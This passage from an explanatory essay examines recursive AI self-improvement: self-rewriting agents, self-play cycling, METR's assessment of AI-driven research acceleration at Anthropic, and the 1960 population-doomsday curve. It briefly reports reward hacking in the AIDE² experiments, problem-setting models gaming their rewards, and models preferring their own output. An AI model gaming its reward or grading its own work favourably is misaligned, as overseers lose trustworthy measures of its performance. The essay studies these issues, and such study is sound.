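4. The new version takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps weaker versions, because one of them may lead to a breakthrough later. Over 80 rounds, the program acquired better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a form of peer review. It did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

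In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive, the rules for choosing parents and the step that suggested what to change were all fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that last step editable. The new system gained about as much on coding as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers then moved agents that had evolved on those two tasks to a new one, grading olympiad mathematics. The agents still produced better successors, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, not the part that does the task. This is some of the best evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, though the researchers say it does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

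AIDE², the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, rewrites an agent that does AI research. Every version gets the same budget, so a higher score reflects better methods rather than more spending. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four sets of tasks not used in the selection, the best version matched or beat a commercial agent that people had spent two years developing. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure) fell from 55% to 32%, although selection by score might have been expected to increase it. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

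The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gaps between them did not shrink. There was little reason to expect them to, because the human-built agent did all the rewriting in this run. Each change built on the last, but the improved agents were never used to make further changes.

According to the survey, A-Evolve-Training (Shi and colleagues, 2026) changed the model itself. For several weeks, without human involvement, it chose data and training methods for a 30-billion-parameter model, ran the training and decided what to keep. It placed eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

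| System | Rounds | Score before | Score after | What judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 20.0% | 50.0% | SWE-bench, a set of software problems |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 14.2% | 30.7% | Polyglot, coding tasks in several languages |
| AIDE² | 99 | 0.703 | 0.778 | Hidden tests on AI research tasks |
| A-Evolve-Training | 4 | – | 0.86 (best human entry: 0.87) | Public leaderboard |

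Other programs search for better algorithms instead of rewriting themselves. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to modify programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found faster code for matrix multiplication, better schedules for data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips, and Google used the discoveries in its own AI infrastructure. By 2026, engineers were using the same approach to arrange code in very large computing systems and to speed up encryption on AI chips. POISE (Xia and colleagues, 2026) searches for better algorithms for training language models. These improvements can reach the next generation of AI only through a company's ordinary development process.

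The gains from self-rewriting may not be due to self-improvement. *Dalek* cites a comparison by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which automatically rewriting the harness did not consistently beat spending the same budget on more computation per task, and the gains carried over poorly to new tasks. This is a serious objection to results that come only from the benchmark that guided the search. It is weaker against AIDE², which had a fixed budget and did well on new tasks.

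Self-rewriting may also reach a limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that an agent's performance will level off if the range of changes it can make is fixed, and that acceleration can last only while new kinds of change keep becoming available. SICA, another agent that edits its own code, may be an example, since *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as SICA's critical negative result.

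### Why self-play goes round in circles

Some programs have improved greatly through self-play, in which a program trains against itself or its earlier versions. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and later programs used self-play to become superhuman at chess and Go. People designed the learning algorithms, which did not change as the programs improved.

Self-play also produces the clearest real oscillation in this field. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only to beat its previous version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The table counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

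| Newest version | Score against the previous version | Score against a player who always picks rock | Average score against all three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rock | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The program's ability oscillates when measured against one fixed opponent and stays the same when measured against all three strategies. It seems to improve forever because each new version beats the last. The cycle is possible because the opponent changes along with the player, so the system has a second changing quantity, which can produce oscillation.

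The usual remedy is to train against a population of past versions. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new version learns to beat the average of all earlier ones. Suppose the first version plays rock, and the program changes strategy only when another would do strictly better. It then plays paper for three rounds, until scissors does better against the accumulated history, then scissors for six rounds, rock for nine, paper for 12, and so on.

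The newest version never stops switching, but it switches less and less often, and each strategy's share of the history approaches a third. No opponent can beat that mixture on average. The newest version alone is as easy to beat as ever, so a developer should use a random mixture of past versions instead. A more elaborate method, policy-space response oracles, calculates which mixture of existing versions is hardest to exploit and trains the next version against it.

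Rock-paper-scissors has no single strategy that does well against everything, but richer games might. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and simulated battles determined which ones were kept. In each round, a new program evolved to beat the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment from 96 starting programs and varied how many past champions each new program had to face.

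They then counted cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against up to ten past champions, instead of only the latest, cut the number of cycles by 77%. They also tested the evolved programs against 317 human-written programs not used in training. The share that the evolved programs beat or tied rose over the rounds, whether or not they had trained against a long history of champions. Finding a cycle therefore does not prove that progress has stopped.

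Changing opponents mainly helped programs compete against a wider range of rivals. Programs that each evolved against just one fixed opponent beat or tied only 28% of human-written programs on average, while one program from the multi-round experiment beat or tied about 85%. But the changes became smaller with each round, partly because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opponents that the next one faces. Training against a long history of opponents therefore made the system less likely to cycle and more likely to level off.

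This kind of cycling requires an opponent that adapts. A program that looks for faster matrix multiplication has none, so there is no reason to expect its results to cycle. Kumar and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a closer parallel, since attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. If AI capability ever oscillated for this reason, it would probably do so in contests like these, not in research as a whole.

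### Models that set their own problems

Language models can also play against themselves by inventing problems to solve. In R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025), two copies of one model, a Challenger and a Solver, start with no human-written tasks. The Challenger earns a reward for posing problems at the edge of the Solver's ability, so it has to find harder ones as the Solver improves. *SPADE* (2026) describes a similar method that rewards problems the model solves only some of the time. This kind of self-play works very well when a program can check the answers, as in coding and formal mathematics.

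Self-improving programs typically fail by narrowing rather than cycling. Dineen and colleagues (2026) found that problem-setters settle on the few kinds of problem that earn a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) concluded that such loops collapse by default unless developers control which examples enter the training data and tie the reward to something real.

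Self-play for software agents also differs from chess, where playing better is the whole aim. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) notes that the problem-setter has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the solver does. The problem-setter can win its game without teaching the solver anything useful, so developers don't want the two to play long enough to exploit the rules fully. More self-play can therefore be worse, even without a cycle.

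### Does a loop need an independent test?

Zenil and colleagues argue that a model cannot keep improving just by learning to reproduce its own output. Let Q be the range of outputs that the old model produces, with their probabilities, and let R be the same for its successor. If the successor trains only on the old model's output, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The successor can't change H(Q), the randomness of the old model's output. D(Q‖R), which measures how far R is from Q, is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Sampling errors may make a real successor different, but they don't tend to make it better. If the model also grades its own changes, a rising score may mean only that it is more consistent with itself.

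Through self-play, a chess program can generate all its own training games and become superhuman, but the rules of chess determine who won. In computer-checked mathematics, a model can invent both the theorems and the proofs, but the checker still rejects invalid steps. Zenil and colleagues count both the rules and the checker as independent tests, so these examples don't contradict their argument. They do make it much narrower, because a loop may need no people and almost no outside data, as long as something other than the model's own judgment can show that it is wrong.

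Two results from 2026 are harder to reconcile with the argument against loops that have no independent test. Lee and Liang gave a model questions without answers, had it filter its own solutions, and improved its mathematics, science and coding. Zhang, Bai and colleagues improved a model's coding by training it on its own output, with no judge. Neither result refutes the argument, because the first method filters solutions and the second discards unlikely outputs, so the successor does not learn to copy its predecessor exactly. Such training can make a model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. These gains should run out, but nobody yet knows where. The argument is best read as a limit on how long such a loop can improve, since both models did improve.

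A model working alone can also run some independent tests. For example, the factors of a large number are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them. Whenever checking an answer is much easier than finding it, a model can find answers that are new to it and confirm that they are right.

Much of AI research has good tests. A developer can measure whether code runs, how much computing power it uses and how well a new model predicts text it has never seen. Zenil's argument therefore doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. It applies more strongly to decisions about what to work on. A proof checker accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones, so a loop could produce valid proofs forever without learning anything of value. Ho and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models on 1,099 research proposals and found that the models consistently overrated the proposals.

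Partway through the A-Evolve-Training run, the research loop's internal score kept reaching new records while its performance on an independent, external target stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Without the external target, it would have had no way to tell that the internal score had become misleading.

### From a few rounds to a whole research system

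The most important question for an intelligence explosion is whether an improved agent is better at finding the next improvement, because that determines whether improvements come faster and faster. To test this, AIDE²'s developers had the best agent from the first half of their run do the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps each, and the human-built agent do it in three others. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent's runs got close to their final level in about 20 steps, against about 40 for the others, but three runs each are too few to tell a real difference from luck. The developers could not afford more runs, because this test is expensive even with small programs.

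A longer run would not be enough to show whether a company's progress would level off. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have scored above 100% on SWE-bench however capable it became, so its scores would eventually have to level off. Its language model was also frozen, so if rewriting the harness stopped helping, that might only mean that the model needed retraining, which AI companies do between generations. Levelling off in such experiments is therefore weak evidence that a company's progress would level off too. Continued gains are equally weak evidence of runaway improvement, since each AIDE² rewrite took only about two hours and did not require a new model or data centre.

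These experiments also cannot show whether late restraint would make AI progress oscillate, because they include no investors, regulators or chip shortages. They are much more useful for showing how a particular loop can fail and for testing remedies with few resources, such as training on a population of past versions or keeping the original data.

Fully recursive loops, in which the improved system then improves the process that produced it, remain rare. Nearly all the work in Chen and colleagues' survey improves a system against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the results. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that act in physical or simulated environments, also found few fully recursive systems. The most advanced loops are probably inside the leading AI companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish.

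## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In 2026 the leading companies published some measurements. Anthropic let outside researchers study its internal data, OpenAI estimated how many research tasks its AI agents could finish alone, and Google DeepMind reported on the pace of its progress.

People who cite these figures often conflate three claims: that AI helps with research, that research is faster as a result, and that the speed-up compounds, because faster research produces AI that speeds up research even more. The evidence that AI helps is very strong. The evidence that research is faster is decent at one company and mixed elsewhere. There is little direct evidence yet that the speed-up compounds.

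### How much of the work does AI do?

Salvaggio notes that by May 2026, Claude was writing 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, merged into its software. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code in the second quarter of that year as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

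Other Anthropic figures, reported by Tom's Hardware, measure what the models can do. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't mean Anthropic can now train models 52 times as fast, since its engineers have presumably already removed the easy inefficiencies from the code it uses.

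OpenAI estimated how often agents complete research tasks without human help, grouping them by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work: it was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

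A success rate of 46% saves less than 46% of the work, because somebody has to check the results and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. At March's rate of 23%, giving the task to an agent would take 3.3 hours of the person's time on average, more than doing it alone. At October's rate of 46%, it would take 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%. So doubling the success rate can turn a slight loss of time into a modest saving, and further gains would save a lot more.

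OpenAI's researchers clearly think AI agents are worth paying for. In mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, put the figure at $2,400 at list prices. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI also calculated that agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

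All these figures are about carrying out research that people have chosen. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models make research choices themselves, by giving the models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in coding skill could not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

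If a laboratory could get the same gain on all its experiments, its software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast under Tadepalli's formula, in which progress is proportional to compute^0.45. But nobody has shown that the gain carries over from eight tasks to a whole company, and *TasteVal* did not measure whether any laboratory had become faster.

### Has research become faster?

The obvious way to test whether AI speeds up work is to time people with and without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this with software developers, but the experiment has become hard to run. By February, METR (2026) considered its latest data only very weak evidence, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Developers who used several agents at once were also difficult to time. Surveys aren't much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's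 staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

METR therefore looked at the models that the research produced. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. The results are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In outline, the method was this:

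1. METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI.
2. It included unreleased models, and dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them.
3. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.
4. It used data on computing power and staff, together with the interviews, to judge what had caused the change.

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is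 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The newer, unreleased models are important evidence because they make it much harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone.

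METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors 0.2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

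The 80% figure is the weakest of the main findings because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

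Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

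### Why Google DeepMind saw no speed-up

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and to investment in the organisation.

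A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His statement and the earlier one could both be true. If research keeps getting harder, a laboratory needs more and more help just to maintain its pace, and AI could supply that help without the pace rising. Naam (2026) similarly argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that better AI may be necessary just to keep progress going at the present rate. Alternatively, the laboratory may have changed its mind, or Kavukcuoglu may have been more enthusiastic in the interview than the data justified.

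Google's data are therefore evidence against an industry-wide speed-up, though they don't show that AI is useless for research. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or its slow progress before late 2025 may make its later progress look faster than it is.

### Why people feel much faster than their company

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company's speedup could be much smaller than each researcher's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large the gap might be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

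Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so if the compute for experiments is fixed, research labour must grow by the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas have become harder to find during a year of faster progress, so the figure today may be about ten.

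That is close to the 12 from the polls, but it isn't strong confirmation. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which METR would not have found surprising, the same reasoning requires only 2.1 to 2.6 times as much labour. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, reached a lower figure by starting from the eightfold increase in code. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good as the old and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but others at METR disagree.

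| What someone measured or inferred | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed at their own work, in polls of Anthropic's staff | 12 times |
| Research labour needed to explain a doubled pace (Cotra) | About 10 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times |
| Output per Anthropic researcher, from coding agents alone (Kwa) | More than 2 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores (METR) | 1.9 times |
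| The same, with all developers' models included (METR) | 1.4 times |
| Google DeepMind's internal capability index | No significant speed-up |

Only the last three rows are about the speed of progress. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) similarly warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of code and experiments, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. The report also announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

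### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Self-amplification would require progress to keep speeding up even if computing power and the number of researchers stopped growing, so a one-off doubling of the pace would not be an explosion. This can't be tested directly with the companies' records, because both inputs kept growing throughout.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues, a required gain of about 15% a point and a reported gain of 9%, imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both estimates put AI below the threshold, but the size of the gap matters a great deal because the models improve every few months.

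Naam's essay appeared in September, before METR's assessment, and argued among other things that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings weaken that argument considerably but don't affect Naam's other points, such as that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

Because research needs ever more resources, however, even a steady pace of progress can mean that AI is contributing more each year. In the standard model of research, keeping up twice the old pace requires inputs to grow ninefold a year, instead of the threefold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, because ideas get harder to find twice as quickly. If people and chips still supply only a threefold increase, AI has to supply another threefold increase every year. So if Anthropic's software progress stays at double its old speed for several years, AI's contribution must be growing quickly. One year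 is too short to establish this, since the extra difficulty has had little time to build up.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers had seen only "signs of life". Most of the current speed-up therefore comes from people working with AI. It could stall if AI improved faster than people's ability to direct it, or grow sharply if AI learned to work without them.

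AIDE²'s developers compared an improved agent with the original at finding further improvements, but only on a small scale. A larger experiment is still missing. A company could run one by giving several generations of its models the same research budget and measuring how much each improved the next system. The test of making training code faster comes closest, and its results rose steeply, but it covers one narrow part of AI research. *TasteVal* covers a more important part, and newer models also do much better on it. Neither test measured whether the resulting successor was a better researcher.

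### Are the measurements about the right kind of work?

Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check. Developers train models on this kind of task by rewarding answers that pass the check. Progress on such tasks is real, but it may not extend to the rest of research. Salvaggio cites a study in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference. Without seeing the papers, the agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results. The human researchers then graded the agents. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the research. They ignored feedback and continued with approaches that obviously did not work.

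*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found similar weaknesses in six recent models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the required standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, so benchmark scores can be a poor guide to usefulness.

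The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for a loop in which AI decides which improvements to keep. This preference fits Salvaggio's worry that agents based on the same model will converge on the same ideas.

In a later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) quantified the gap between benchmarks and real work by comparing task horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark estimates predicted. This is a strong argument against reading benchmark horizons literally, but a weaker argument that AI isn't speeding up research,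 because OpenAI's agents still nearly tripled their success rate in seven months on tasks of four to eight hours.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered objections like these in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The first came from a reader called Jim, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. But self-improvement requires AI to be good at AI research, not at every job, and Patel argued that computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics. Better AI research would then produce models that are better at everything else.

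Cindy Wu, another critic, replied that somebody has to define what to measure. Wu thinks most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game, and creating the data to go with them. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which are ordinary work for machine-learning researchers.

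Patel's reply holds for the first stage of training, where the measure is easy to obtain and closely related to the goal. It doesn't address Salvaggio's objection about deciding which question to ask and when to give up on an approach. *TasteVal* is better evidence on that point, since the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. Its results may differ from the NeurIPS study's because the tasks were different. Comparing efficiency requires a way to score the results, so *TasteVal*'s tasks must have had a measurable goal, while the NeurIPS questions left the agents to decide what would count as an answer. AI may therefore speed up the many parts of AI research that have clear goals and leave people to do the rest, which would then limit the overall pace.

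### Is there any sign of a slowdown or a cycle?

None of these records shows capability falling. OpenAI's reported success rates on both the shorter and the longer tasks were higher in October than in March, Google DeepMind's index rose steadily, and Anthropic's rose faster than before.

Some forecasters expected the faster pace to be temporary. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that task horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have jumped ahead because it was unusually large, in which case progress in later models would slow towards the old pace. Progress at Anthropic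 had not slowed by October, but the first prediction also covers 2027.

The records are too short to rule out a cycle. METR's comparison covers 31 months, and only the last 12 come after the change of pace. In Hutchinson's equation, a full cycle lasts at least four times the delay, so one would fit within 12 months only if the restraint took less than three months to act. Investors and governments usually take longer. Anthropic's scores show a slow stretch followed by a fast one, which could be the first half of a cycle in the pace of progress.

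The early stages of levelling off would be just as hard to detect. On a logistic curve, capability that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate. METR could not distinguish an acceleration of 1.1 from one of 2.9, so it could not detect a 10% slowdown.

If the scores flattened, the tests might be the reason. Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, which leaves less room for further gains to show. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model could also cause a gap in the data, even if its researchers worked as fast as ever.

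## What became of earlier curves that pointed to a date?

The companies' records cover too few years to distinguish runaway growth from the early part of another pattern. People have used longer growth curves to calculate the date of a singularity since at least 1960. The best-known date was 13 November 2026.

### A date for doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published that date in *Science* in 1960. Most population models assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may get better at keeping its members alive. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) contrasts people with bacteria, which multiply exponentially in ideal conditions but cannot think of ways to improve those conditions.

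In their equation, each person's contribution to growth rises with the number of people, N:

dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

This is the power law with p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is

N = C/(t* − t)^k

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. The best fit had k = 0.99, C = 179 billion (with time in years) and t* = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. So p is about 2, and the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and they named Friday the 13th as a joke, since the margin of error was far too wide to identify a day.

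The table compares the formula with the actual population. The figures up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the last one from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
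| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades the forecast looked slightly too low. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date. The population then quickly fell behind. The formula's prediction passed 8.3 billion in 2004 and reached 179 billion a year before doomsday.

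The population's growth rate was a better test of the formula than its total. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970. By 1999 the formula required about 3.6%, but actual growth had averaged 1.5% since 1987. The total stayed above the formula's prediction for more than 20 years after growth peaked because the population had built up a lead beforehand, so anyone who compared only the totals learned of the slowdown two decades late.

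The early fit was also worse than it looked. Von Foerster and his colleagues reported a typical error of about 7%, but their formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, less than a third of the later estimate in the table. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined the claim with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In his analysis, growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, and the extrapolated singularity is in 2030. The two fits use different data and give dates within four years of each other, but the population will not become infinite on either date.

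### The restraint that nobody fitted

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. According to an analysis quoted in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably now having too few children to replace itself, for the first time. A Chinese news report on the research, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), gives the estimate as about 2.2 children per woman or fewer. The researchers expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the United Nations expects 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Low fertility takes decades to stop growth. Even with a peak in 2056, the population would keep growing for 30 years after births fell below replacement, because large younger generations have yet to have their children.

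The data available in 1960 showed almost no sign of the coming slowdown. If von Foerster's equation had included a ceiling of 10 billion people, with growth multiplied by (1 − population/10 billion), growth in 1804 would have been only 10% slower. That difference is hard to see in rough historical estimates. Around 1960 the population was slightly above the curve, whereas a ceiling would suggest a population below it. Population size probably didn't cause the slowdown. Birth rates fell as child survival, schooling, incomes and contraception improved, none of which were in the formula.

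The stated error of 5.5 years could not cover this possibility, because it was calculated on the assumption that the hyperbola would continue to apply. It may have been too small even on that assumption. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the formula, points out that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also fits reasonably well. Johansen and Sornette fitted a curve of the same kind to data up to 1998, four decades more than the original fit had used, and got 2078, about half a century later than the original date.

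Everyone knew in 1960 that the population could not become infinite. With a year to go, it would have had to double in six months, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza later used limits on human reproduction to remove the singularity from the model, as Sandberg explains. But growth of 3.6% a year, which the formula required in 1999, is biologically possible. A different limit ended the trend before population growth reached the foreseeable biological one. Similarly, another limit could end a trend in AI before it reaches the physical limits of computing, which are easy to calculate and probably very far away.

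Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would work like a thermostat to hold the population steady by keeping the average family just above two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. World fertility is now close to that level, largely through the separate decisions of families. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says the prediction was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha thinks its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. This is one admirer's recollection, but the original paper's subtitle does make the forecast conditional on growth continuing as before.

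Population growth and AI share an amplifying loop, in which more minds produce better technology, which supports more minds. They differ more in what restrains growth. Parents bear most of the burden of raising a child and get little of the benefit of a larger world population, whereas a company that runs more copies of a useful AI system gets the revenue. AI would not slow in the way birth rates fell as long as extra copies earn at least what they cost to run.

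### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation in 1993. Johansen and Sornette set out the model in three assumptions:

1. Output per person stays at subsistence level. Whenever technology allows more output, the population grows until everyone is as poor as before.
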